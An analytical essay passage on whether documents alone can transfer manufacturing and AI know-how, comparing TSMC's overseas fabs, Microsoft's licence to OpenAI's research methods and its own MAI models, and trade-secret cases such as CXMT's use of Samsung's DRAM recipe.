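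TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, is a closer comparison. It also began volume production in late 2024, but TSMC set up its Japanese subsidiary in December 2021, 13 months after the Arizona one. Kumamoto therefore took about three years from the subsidiary's creation to volume production, while Arizona took about four. Kumamoto had the easier task because it makes specialised chips with older technology, so Arizona's extra year can't all be attributed to building in the United States.

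The accounts for 2025 show how differently TSMC's plants abroad did financially. The figures are in billions of New Taiwan dollars.

| Location | Revenue | Operating income | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 66.8 | 5.4 | 16.1 |
| Nanjing, China | 70.8 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 14.8 | −14.2 | −9.8 |
| Washington state | 7.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Dresden, Germany (not yet producing) | 0 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

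Kumamoto's operating loss was almost as large as its revenue, although Wei said in October of that year that its yield was good. The subsidiary then made NT$2.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A new plant can lose a lot of money simply because it has expensive machines and too few orders, so early losses don't show that the transfer failed. Chen reports that weak orders also delayed the second Kumamoto fab.

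The Washington plant shows the same thing over a longer period. It lost money in 2025, nearly three decades after its founding, but a plant that could not make the process work would hardly have lasted so long. Nanjing had operating income equal to 38 percent of its revenue, against Arizona's 8 percent, so being outside Taiwan doesn't in itself make a plant unprofitable, though none of these figures measures yield.

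### Why documentation was not the problem

TSMC reportedly lacked people who could install the machines at its Arizona plant, but once it had installed them, yields were good from the trial wafers onwards. On this account, Arizona is not a case of a company failing to reproduce a method it had written down. In such a case, the plant would have had its machines, staff and instructions and still made too many bad chips.

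A better manual might have helped the installers somewhat, but Liu complained that too few workers had the right experience, and TSMC could not have solved that by writing more documentation. The union disputes, the water supply and the cost of building in Phoenix had even less to do with documents.

TSMC never tried to run the Arizona plant from its written process alone, and the money it spent on training and postings suggests that it did not expect this to work. The plant's success therefore does not show that documentation is enough. The transfer was expensive but successful, which supports the view that moving a difficult process takes a lot of expert help and counts against the stronger claim that such a process cannot be moved successfully at all.

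## Microsoft's licensed access to OpenAI's methods

Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are separate companies, whereas the Arizona transfer took place within TSMC. A contract governs what Microsoft may take from OpenAI. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and has invested $13 billion in it, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. Although Microsoft also has enormous data centres and many skilled engineers, its own language models were well behind OpenAI's in 2025. The claim that they had nearly caught up by late 2026 rests mostly on Microsoft's own figures.

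Microsoft licensed both a product and, to some extent, the method for making it. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, its *parameters*, until it does its task well. The final values are the *model weights*. A company that has the weights and the code for running them can use the model and train it further, but it still lacks the methods used to make the model, such as how the developer chose the training text, set up the training and fixed problems. An unpublished method of this kind is an *algorithmic secret*.

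### What the licence covered

*Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (Semafor, June 2024) reported, citing people familiar with the deal, that Microsoft had rights to products OpenAI had launched but not to its most secret research. In practice, Microsoft often saw products long before their launch, because the two companies worked together to bring them to market. Some Microsoft engineers also needed to know OpenAI's algorithms intimately to build the computing systems that trained its models.

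On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) published its and Microsoft's description of a new agreement that separated rights to models and products from rights to research. "Research IP" (intellectual property) meant "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", which is close to a contractual definition of algorithmic secrets. Research IP also included models that OpenAI built only for research or internal use.

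Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032. Its rights to research would end after 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks.

OpenAI listed several things that did not count as research IP: model architecture, model weights, the code for running models, the code for finetuning them (training them further for particular uses), and data centre technology. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these, so the exclusion presumably meant that the earlier end date did not apply to them.

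The list does not include the code for *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. That code probably counted as research IP because it embodies development methods. If so, Microsoft also had rights to it, but for a shorter time.

The companies wrote that Microsoft's rights to research would "remain", so it must already have had some before October 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Semafor's account from the year before. Perhaps the earlier rights covered the methods behind launched models but not experimental work, or the terms had changed in between.

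Microsoft (2026) announced another revision of its agreement with OpenAI on 27 April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence, which was exclusive in the companies' earlier joint statement, became non-exclusive. The announcement did not mention research IP. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, infers that the "until AGI" condition has gone, but it bases this on the revenue-sharing terms. The research rights may have continued on the 2025 terms.

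| Date | OpenAI's models and products | OpenAI's confidential methods | Microsoft's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (as Semafor reported) | Rights to launched products | No rights to early research | No independent AGI work; limited training computation |
| October 2025 | Rights through 2032 | Rights until AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Free to pursue AGI, with limits if it used OpenAI's technology |
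| April 2026 | Non-exclusive rights through 2032 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the computation it could use to train a model. The Decoder, an AI news site, adds that the bar on independent AGI work would have lasted until 2030.

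A rule of thumb shows how such a cap restricts a developer:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

According to Lockwood's notes on MAI-Base-1, a model Microsoft trained later, it read 30 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) in pretraining and had 35 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token). That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Under a cap of that size, Microsoft could have doubled the active parameters only by halving the text. Goldman and Kahn do not say how high the real cap was, so it is unclear how much it limited Microsoft.

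### Access in practice

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to run its new AI division. By June he was studying the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4, according to Semafor's sources. Some people at OpenAI "bristled" at the arrangement, since Microsoft was becoming a competitor as well as a partner. Semafor's reporter thought OpenAI as a whole was not very nervous, partly because whatever Microsoft saw would soon be out of date.

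Relations were worse by the autumn. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that spends some seconds working on a problem before it answers (Fortune, 2024). This technique is known as *chain of thought*. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users, partly to keep it from competitors, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

On a video call with senior leaders of both companies that autumn, Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked. The Information reports that he was annoyed because OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation on how it had made the model think before answering. The account gives only Microsoft's side, since it comes from three people who worked there, one who was on the call and two who heard about it afterwards. OpenAI may have believed that the contract entitled Microsoft to the finished product but not to an explanation of the method behind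 it. A year later, the companies agreed on a definition of research IP that seems to cover such a method.

This dispute arose because OpenAI had not handed over the documents. It does not show that know-how is hard to transfer, since nobody tried to follow a complete set of instructions and failed. If anything, the complaint suggests that Suleyman, who had spent years building AI systems, expected the documentation to be useful.

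It also suggests that Microsoft's rights to a launched model did not come with a ready explanation of how OpenAI had trained it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft's engineers might eventually have worked out the method themselves, and asking was quicker.

### The models Microsoft built

Microsoft released MAI-1-preview in August 2025. TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025) describes it as the company's first entirely in-house foundation model (a general-purpose model that can support many products). On 28 August it ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek ranked higher.

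Microsoft trained the model on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, quotes Suleyman as saying Microsoft's model was "punching way above its weight". Suleyman said some of the techniques behind this efficiency came from the open-source community, so at least part of Microsoft's method was public and needed no licence.

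The October agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI. In November Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team, which included researchers hired from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Goldman and Kahn that the old restrictions had been "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size, and acknowledged that it would take several years to get fully onto the path to matching the best existing models.

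By June 2026 he sounded more confident. As Microsoft prepared to release seven new models, he told Semafor that his division had, in six months, more or less matched what had been "state of the art just a few months ago".

The six months seem to run from the contract revision. In Inc. Russia's report on Microsoft's conference that June, Suleyman dates the company's formal freedom to about six months earlier and calls these very early days. But his division was then more than two years old and had already trained a foundation model, so Microsoft had been learning for much longer than the roughly six months it had been free to compete at full scale.

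The claim to be only a few months behind depends mainly on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, human raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus.

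Another Microsoft page reports slightly weaker results, with 95.9 percent on AIME 2025 and "parity" with Sonnet 4.6. Both differences are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference of 1.1 percentage points is about a third of a problem, averaged over repeated attempts. If each of the 1,276 comparisons counts as one vote, the margin of error on the win rate is about 2.7 points either way, so a 52 percent win rate could be described as either a narrow preference or a tie.

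The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) gave a less favorable outside assessment, placing MAI-Thinking-1 roughly on par with DeepSeek V3.2 based on the published benchmarks. Microsoft was still behind the frontier in language models but close to it in images, where its MAI-Image-2.5 ranked second on Arena's leaderboard, behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and ahead of Google's models.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. Pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Microsoft reported that the model beat rival open-weight models, whose weights others can download, in internal tests. Exame notes that this result does not show how the model compares with the best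 closed models. Microsoft had not yet finished the later stages of training, which turn a base model into a useful product.

The latest results, from Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (17 November 2026), put MAI Code 2 at 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the price, and at 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5 percent of the price. If these figures hold up, Microsoft has improved a great deal in the 15 months since it ranked 13th.

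However, a model that reaches 98 percent of a rival's score can still fail much more often. If the rival solves 95 percent of the tasks in a test, the model solves about 93 percent and fails 38 percent more often. If the rival solves only half, the model fails just 2 percent more often. The figures are also Microsoft's own, and coding is only one of the things a frontier model has to do well.

### Whether the licence should have made Microsoft a frontier developer

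One reading of this history is that access to code and weights was not enough. Microsoft had access by June 2024 at the latest, and 14 months later its language model ranked 13th. Its licence was exclusive, so none of the companies ahead of it had an equivalent licence. Two years after Suleyman began studying OpenAI's algorithms, his reasoning model was about as good as one from DeepSeek, which had no such rights.

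The comparison with DeepSeek is less damaging than it looks. Semafor describes DeepSeek as having relied on *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Suleyman refuses to allow this. According to its technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) also kept text generated by language models out of pretraining and tried to remove any that had got into the data it collected. So Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models but chose not to train on their outputs. It described the resulting capabilities as "learned, not inherited", and conceded that inherited ones are faster to acquire.

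A different reading is that the case says little about whether methods transfer, because Microsoft had other reasons to be behind. The contract is the most obvious. It limited how much computation Microsoft could use, and a developer with excellent methods and too little computation will still build a mediocre model. In simplified form:

effective computation = *C* × *A*

*C* is the number of calculations in training, and *A* is how much each one achieves, which depends on the developer's methods. OpenAI's methods would have helped Microsoft by raising *A*, while the cap limited *C*. A model's leaderboard rank reflects *C* × *A*. If MAI-1-preview had 15 percent of a rival's computation, as the chip counts for Microsoft and xAI very roughly suggest, it needed methods almost seven times as efficient to match that rival. Its 13th place therefore doesn't show whether its methods were good or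 poor.

Microsoft improved quickly after the limits ended in October 2025, which fits this explanation. But it also hired more researchers and bought better chips around the same time, so the improvement does not show that the cap was the main obstacle.

Microsoft also had little reason to compete at first. In June 2024 Semafor's reporter did not think Microsoft was training anything on OpenAI's scale, because spending tens of billions of dollars on a model made no sense when the company could use OpenAI's. He thought Microsoft wanted to "keep those muscles fresh" in case it needed them. That reason had weakened by the end of 2024. Suleyman said in November 2025 that his division had been working towards self-sufficiency for "the past year or so", in Goldman and Kahn's words.

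OpenAI was only partly willing to share its methods. The quarrel over o1 is the clearest sign of this, and Microsoft added OpenAI to the list of competitors in its annual report in 2024. Their relationship resembled what Szulanski called an arduous relationship, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back. Microsoft's position was quite different from that of TSMC's engineers in Phoenix, whose colleagues in Taiwan wanted them to succeed.

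It is also unclear whether Microsoft ever tried to reproduce OpenAI's methods. In its public accounts of the MAI models, Microsoft stresses that it built the training system and processed the data itself. Those accounts rule out distillation, but an engineer who had studied OpenAI's code could still have used an idea from it without copying any output. The 2025 agreement gave Microsoft some reason to avoid this, since any AGI it developed with OpenAI's technology would be subject to limits on computation. OpenAI described those limits as far above what the leading models of the day required, so they were probably not a strong deterrent.

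If Microsoft made no serious attempt, the transfer may never have got past what Szulanski calls initiation, and the MAI models are not evidence that it failed. The second reading is therefore the better one for the period up to October 2025. After that, the contract is a much weaker explanation, but Microsoft's results are also much better, so the later period is little evidence that access did not help.

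### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most direct evidence would be a record of what Microsoft's engineers read and what they did with it. Suppose they had applied one of OpenAI's training methods to a small model, working from full documentation, and compared the result with OpenAI's own model of the same size. A close match would mean that a skilled recipient could work from the documents, while a persistent shortfall with the same data and computation would be evidence of stickiness. Both companies may have such records, since their engineers worked together for years.

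Independent tests that hold computation constant would also help, because they isolate *A*. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient in pretraining as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. If so, Microsoft would need only one to three units of computation for a result that needed 12 from DeepSeek. If outsiders confirmed the claim, it would be hard to argue that Microsoft still lacks good methods. They would still have to find out whether those methods came from OpenAI, public research, people Microsoft had hired or its own experiments.

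Comparing individual methods could help show where Microsoft's progress came from. OpenAI apparently documented some of its techniques for Microsoft but, at least for a time, not the one behind o1. If Microsoft's staff mastered the documented techniques much sooner than equally difficult ones they had to work out alone, the documents were valuable. If both took about as long, Microsoft's progress probably came more from its own engineers and computers.

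The end of Microsoft's research rights may provide another test. If the 2025 terms still apply, the rights will expire by the end of 2030. Inc. Russia reports that Suleyman wants Microsoft to be building all its frontier models itself by that year. If Microsoft's progress then slows relative to that of companies that never had a licence, it was probably still learning from OpenAI.

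## Chip processes taken without consent

Microsoft had a contractual right to at least some of OpenAI's methods, but several chipmakers have been accused of using a competitor's process without any such right. Court cases partly record what these chipmakers obtained and what they went on to make. The fullest record concerns ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company that began making an advanced memory chip about seven years after an engineer removed notes on the process from Samsung. CXMT also had former Samsung engineers, a lot of public money and years to adapt the process to its own machines, so the notes only partly explain its success.

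### What reached CXMT

CXMT makes DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of computers and phones. In 2016 Samsung became the first company to sell 18-nanometre DRAM. It had spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.2 billion) on the technology over five years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?* The industry counts 18 nanometres as part of the "10-nanometre class", so news reports that use either term usually mean the same process.

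The document at the centre of the case is Samsung's *process recipe plan*. It lists some 600 manufacturing steps in order, with the operating conditions for each and the maker and model of the machine, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Blackmail, poaching and theft* describes it. Investigators say that an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on the process, left Samsung with 12 pages of handwritten notes from the plan in September 2016. (Some press accounts credit the notes to another former employee, Jeon, but the findings reported with his appeal ruling name Park.)

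CXMT's own version of the plan has 615 steps. If the notes covered about as many, they averaged 51 steps to a page, or roughly one line each. A line can hold a machine, a temperature and a time, but hardly the reason behind them or a detail like the cooling hose that caused Intel so much trouble. CXMT may have had more than the notes, though, since investigators also found photographs of Samsung's plan in a presentation file.

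CXMT hired former Samsung employees as well as obtaining the information. Kim, a former Samsung department head, ran its first development team, and Yang, a former Samsung executive, ran the second. Jeon managed equipment investment at CXMT after 28 years at Samsung, where he estimated the cost of factory equipment.

### What the courts have decided

South Korean prosecutors had indicted ten people by December 2025, according to Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025). Samsung had announced no legal action against CXMT itself by August 2026.

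In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison and ruled that the leaked data was a "national core technology", according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). The judges concluded that he had used Samsung's technology knowing it had been leaked, according to 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. An appeal court upheld the conviction in October but cut the sentence to five years, partly because Jeon had not worked directly on chip development and had testified in a related case, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Kim received six years and four months after a retrial. Yang and several team leaders are still on trial.

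These rulings settle less than the headlines suggest.

| Claim | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jeon leaked Samsung's 18-nanometre technology and used it at CXMT | Two courts found him guilty, and he now admits it |
| Park took the notes | Investigators' finding; Park is at large and has not stood trial |
| CXMT's own recipe was poor until Park arrived | Jeon's testimony |
| CXMT's second development team knowingly used stolen information | Prosecutors' allegation; most of the remaining defendants say they did not know |
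| The data was instrumental in CXMT's success | Prosecutors' argument |

The last claim matters most for judging whether stolen documents are useful, and it is the hardest to test because a court can convict someone of using a secret without deciding how much the secret helped.

### Seven years from notes to product

Jeon's testimony allows a rough before-and-after comparison. According to the prosecution, CXMT first tried to reproduce the 18-nanometre process from the experience of former Samsung staff, and this was not enough. *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев после основания* (2026), a Russian report on the trial, stresses that this was the prosecution's version and that the court had yet to rule on it. Jeon said that the first recipe was far from complete. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy*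 recounts that after Park joined, the 615 steps came together quickly and their order barely changed again.

By this account, a written recipe gave CXMT something that a group of experienced engineers could not supply from memory. But CXMT also gained Park himself, who had worked on this process and could explain each line of his notes, so nobody can say how useful the notes would have been without him. The engineers working from memory may also have had little time, since CXMT was founded in 2016 and Park's notes date from September of that year. Jeon is also an imperfect witness, because he estimated the cost of machines rather than developing processes, and his cooperation helped shorten his sentence.

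In 2018 CXMT ordered all the equipment it needed to reach its target capacity, for 1.5 trillion won. Jeon testified that no company would buy a whole line at once unless it was sure of its recipe, so he was "100 percent sure" the recipe was Samsung's. The inference is reasonable but not compelling, because a company with state backing could also take that risk without being sure. If he is right, the plan's list of machines saved CXMT from buying and testing equipment piece by piece.

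CXMT did not begin producing 18-nanometre chips until 2023. According to SamMobile (2025), prosecutors say its second team spent the years from 2018 modifying the process to suit CXMT's own equipment. *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* (Chen and Hsiao) also mentions later validation and testing. This is compatible with Jeon's statement that the sequence hardly changed, because engineers can leave 615 steps in the same order and still have to find new gas flows, temperatures and times for many of them.

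CXMT had to make adjustments even if it knew which models of machine Samsung used. It may have bought different models, or newer versions of the same ones. Identical models would probably not have been enough either, since Intel had to check even matching machines against the originals. CXMT's engineers could not take measurements on a Samsung line, so when a film came out wrong they had to work out whether the cause was the machine, an error in the notes or something missing from the notes.

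TSMC's first Arizona plant took about two years from receiving its first machines to volume production, whereas CXMT took about five from ordering its machines to making 18-nanometre chips. The comparison is rough, because TSMC had run its process for years and CXMT was a new company that had never made a memory chip. Still, the gap fits the argument about theft, since CXMT succeeded without the process owner's help but took longer.

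Five years may overstate the delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, CXMT had been making a coarser, 22-nanometre class of DRAM since 2019. If that product used a version of the same recipe, CXMT had something to sell about three years after the notes left Samsung. If not, its staff still had four years of practice running a DRAM factory before the harder process went into production.

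The speed of the transfer also doesn't show how well it worked. The prosecutors' published claims don't include CXMT's yield in 2023, and a company with patient investors can sell chips even if its production line wastes a large share of its wafers.

### Money and people

Hefei's municipal investment company put 14.4 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) into CXMT at its founding, considerably more than Samsung had spent on developing the 18-nanometre process. The 2018 equipment order alone cost nearly as much as that development. So even if the documents had saved CXMT everything Samsung spent on development, it would have had to spend a similar sum on machines before it could use the documents. CXMT did not make an annual profit until 2025, nine years after its founding, and few companies could wait that long.

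Jeon testified, however, that the Chinese government would not invest unless CXMT could achieve 18 nanometres. If that is true, the recipe may have helped CXMT raise some of the money it needed to use the recipe.

Son, Lee and Kim (2026) report in *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* that CXMT also acquired memory patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German chipmaker, and recruited from Qimonda, Infineon, Micron and Taiwan's memory industry. They distinguish these purchases and ordinary hires from the transfer of trade secrets. Prosecutors also allege that CXMT obtained technology from SK hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival, through a supplier.

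CXMT offered the Korean engineers at least twice their previous pay after tax, and Jeon received about 2.9 billion won ($2.2 million) over six years. Industry officials say that many such recruits to Chinese chipmakers lost their jobs within three or four years, once they had passed on the core technology and the factories were running. TSMC posted its Taiwanese engineers to Arizona for three years. The similar length of stay may be a coincidence, but it suggests that CXMT was paying for the same kind of help that TSMC gave its own plant.

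Most of the defendants still on trial give this help even more weight than the prosecution does, and the documents less. They say that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories, and that they knew nothing of any stolen plan. Neither side claims that outsiders made the documents work without help.

CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 7.6 percent in early 2026, making it the world's fourth-largest producer. Samsung had been selling 18-nanometre DRAM for seven years by the time CXMT could make it, but the process was evidently still valuable.

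### TSMC's suits against SMIC

TSMC sued Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a contract chipmaker in Shanghai, in 2003 for infringing its patents and stealing its manufacturing technology. The companies settled in early 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million, and TSMC kept the right to sue again if SMIC broke the agreement, according to The Recorder's *Chip Makers Settle Trade Secrets Suit* (2005).

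TSMC sued again in August 2006. Its complaint alleged that SMIC had used TSMC's secrets to make chips at 0.13 microns and below, and had copied its documents "typographical error for typographical error", according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. Copied typing errors are good evidence of where a text came from. They also suggest that the copier either did not read closely or did not dare to decide which details were irrelevant. Intel deliberately put its own engineers in the second position. But the errors don't show how well the process ran in SMIC's factory.

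*TSMC Wins Case on Chinese Rival SMIC in U.S. Court* (Liu, 2009) reports that in November 2009 a Californian jury agreed with TSMC on 61 of the 65 instances of misappropriation it had presented. The jury therefore found that SMIC had used TSMC's secrets, but it made no finding on how much they helped, because the companies settled before it could rule on damages. *Taiwan semiconductor firm wins legal battle with mainland rival* (China Economic Review) notes that a 2005 settlement had also allowed SMIC to use TSMC's patents. Patents are public and SMIC's use of these was legal, so any progress it made with them after 2005 is not evidence about the effects of theft.

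### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The American memory maker Micron lost far more documents than Samsung did. An employee of its Taiwanese subsidiary took about 900 confidential files with him when he left for United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Son and colleagues write that UMC then tried to use the files to develop DRAM with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company.

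UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, paid $60 million and helped the American government with its case against Jinhua. In February 2024 a federal judge acquitted Jinhua after a non-jury trial. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

Jinhua had the money and a plant that Bloomberg describes as a $6 billion complex, but it lost access to equipment. In 2018, the year of the indictment, the American government barred it from buying components, software and technology from American companies, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. Any slow progress after that could be due to the ban, so the case cannot show whether Micron's files would have been enough for UMC and Jinhua to make a competitive chip. It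 does show that withholding machines can sometimes stop a stolen process from reaching production.

### Which thefts come to light

These cases are a poor guide to how often stolen know-how leads to a product. A theft that ends in a rival chip on the market harms the owner visibly and gives prosecutors a reason to investigate. If the thief never gets the process to work, the owner may never learn of the theft.

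Let *s* be the share of all thefts that succeed, *p* the chance that a successful theft ends in a prosecution, and *q* the chance that a failed one does. Then:

share of prosecuted thefts that succeeded = *sp* ÷ [*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*]

Suppose one theft in five succeeds, and prosecutors pursue half of the successes but only one in 20 of the failures. Of 100 thefts, they would pursue 10 successes and 4 failures. Someone who studied the court records would conclude that 71 percent of thefts succeed, when the true figure is 20 percent.

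The real values of *p* and *q* are unknown, and they may be closer together than in this example. Authorities do not always wait for a product before they act. Investigators found the photographs of Samsung's plan in 2022, a year before CXMT began 18-nanometre production, while searching a server in a different case. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged another former Samsung executive with stealing designs in an attempt to copy an entire chip plant in China, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. He denied the charge.

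Some successful thefts must also be missing from the records. A chip made with a stolen recipe can look much like one developed independently, particularly if the thief has changed the settings to suit its own machines. Their absence would make theft look less rewarding than it is. The opposite bias, towards visible successes, is probably larger, but nobody has the data to check.

Selection matters less for the narrower question of whether such a transfer is possible at all, because one success is enough to show that it is. CXMT appears to be one, though it had experienced staff, ample money and several years to do the work.

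Estimates of the owners' losses need similar care. TSMC's expert witness estimated that SMIC caused about $1 billion in damage, and industry executives guessed that the court would award between $1 billion and $3 billion. TSMC settled for $200 million and about 8 percent of SMIC's shares, according to RTTNews' *SMIC Settles Pending Lawsuits With TSMC*. The settlement doesn't show TSMC's true loss either, because it also reflects what SMIC could afford and how much each side wanted to avoid further litigation.

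South Korean prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won of revenue in 2024, three times what it had spent on developing the process. Lost profit would be smaller. The estimate also depends on what CXMT would have sold in 2024 without Samsung's plan, and on how many of its customers would otherwise have bought from Samsung. Prosecutors had a reason to choose a high figure because they were seeking long sentences, including 20 years for Kim. The defendants would benefit from describing the documents as something a few experienced engineers could have remembered anyway.

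## Why insiders usually copy better than outsiders

CXMT copied Samsung's process from outside, while Intel and TSMC copied processes they already ran. The table compares these three cases with the other three.

| | Szulanski's survey | Intel in the 1990s | Mail Boxes Etc. in Israel | TSMC in Arizona | Microsoft and OpenAI | CXMT and Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Varied | Detailed | Detailed plan and manuals | Presumably detailed | Partial | 12 pages of notes, some photographs |
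| Source's willingness | Varied | High | High | High | Partial | None |
| People moved | Unknown | Engineers worked at both sites | Unknown | More than 1,000 engineers | Some joint work and hiring | Former Samsung staff |
| Recipient's prior skill | Varied | High | New to the business | New staff with up to 18 months' training | High | Experienced recruits in a new company |
| Access to a running original | Unknown | Yes | Probably | Yes | Partial | No |
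| Speed of feedback | Unknown | Fast, with tests after each step | Slow, over years of shop openings | Fast | Weeks for a large training run | Fast, but only from its own line |
| Time to equal performance | Unknown | Almost immediate by the 0.25-micron generation, according to Intel | Unknown; growth stalled, then took off | About two years from the first machines, according to TSMC | More than two years, with equality still unproven | Seven years to a product, with equality unproven |

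The most successful transfers, at Intel in the 1990s and at TSMC in Arizona, had good documents, experienced people and a working original to check against. Because both companies supplied all three, their results don't show how much each contributed. The source's consent doesn't fully explain the outcomes, since Intel's factories struggled in the 1980s even though they belonged to one company, and CXMT eventually made its chips without Samsung's consent.

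The cases differ most in how much documents helped. The Israeli network grew only once the licensee followed the plan, and according to one former Samsung employee, CXMT needed written notes to fill in what its engineers could not remember. But the Dell staff who borrowed Intel's approach could also ask experienced colleagues, and they rated that help far above their written guide.

The times in the last row are not directly comparable. TSMC took two years to reach the same yields as in Taiwan, while CXMT took seven to have a product to sell, at an unknown yield. The two outsiders are also imperfect tests, because Microsoft may never have tried to reproduce OpenAI's methods and CXMT hired former insiders. The reasons for expecting insiders to copy better therefore come largely from theory and from research on larger numbers of companies.

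### Why rivals do not copy an advantage away

*Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) showed how an efficient company can keep its advantage even if anyone is free to try to copy it. Economists would normally expect competitors to copy the company until its advantage disappeared. The paper treated causal ambiguity as a kind of lottery, in which companies enter an industry one after another without knowing beforehand how efficient they will be.

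Suppose each attempt to match the leader costs $1 million. One attempt in five succeeds and brings in $5 million, while the other four bring in nothing and the companies close. The average attempt brings in only what it costs, so nobody else has a reason to try. The successful companies still bring in five times what they spent, and the industry looks very profitable because the failed companies have left it. Lippman and Rumelt's model produces the same pattern of lasting differences in profit, high returns and no further entry, without assuming that large companies have lower costs or that any company can influence prices.

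Klein (2012), in *Why Do Firms Differ?*, notes that the paper was aimed at economists but had little impact on them, and instead became a foundation of research on business strategy.

The lottery explains why imitation can fail, but not why the owner would be better at repeating its own success. If nobody knows why a factory works, its owner may do no better with a second factory than a competitor would. King and Zeithaml (2001) call this problem the causal ambiguity paradox. In *Competencies and firm performance*, they examined it in research with 224 executives in 17 organisations and considered how top and middle managers may experience the ambiguity differently. A company's advantage over outsiders could therefore depend on whom it sends to the new site, since a plant's shift managers may know things about its process that the directors who approved the transfer do not.

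### Rivkin's model of copying

Jan Rivkin of Harvard Business School used a simulation to study when an owner can repeat a success that a rival cannot. His *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), which shares only its main title with the later study of franchise closures, compares a *replicator*, the company copying itself, with an *imitator*, a competitor copying from outside. The model works as follows:

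1. A practice consists of *N* choices. In the simplest version each has two options, such as a hot or a cool oven.
2. Each choice contributes something to performance. The size of the contribution depends on that choice and on *K* others, so *K* can be anything from 0 to *N* − 1.
3. Performance is the average of the contributions. If *f*₁ is the contribution of the first choice, and so on, then performance = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) ÷ *N*.
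4. Some company has found a combination of choices that performs well.
5. The replicator and the imitator both try to reproduce that combination. Neither has perfect information about it, but the replicator's is better.

The structure comes from the *NK model*, which biologists use to study how genes interact. The computer draws the contributions at random, so a company could not work out the best combination from theory. According to *Pseudo-NK*, researchers in economics and management have used variations of the model in dozens of papers in leading journals.

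Rivkin found that the owner's advantage in copying a practice depends on how much the choices that make it up interact. A rival can copy a simple practice as readily as the owner can, and both fail about equally with a highly intricate one. At intermediate levels of complexity, the owner can often reproduce the practice's success while the rival fails, provided that the owner has better information.

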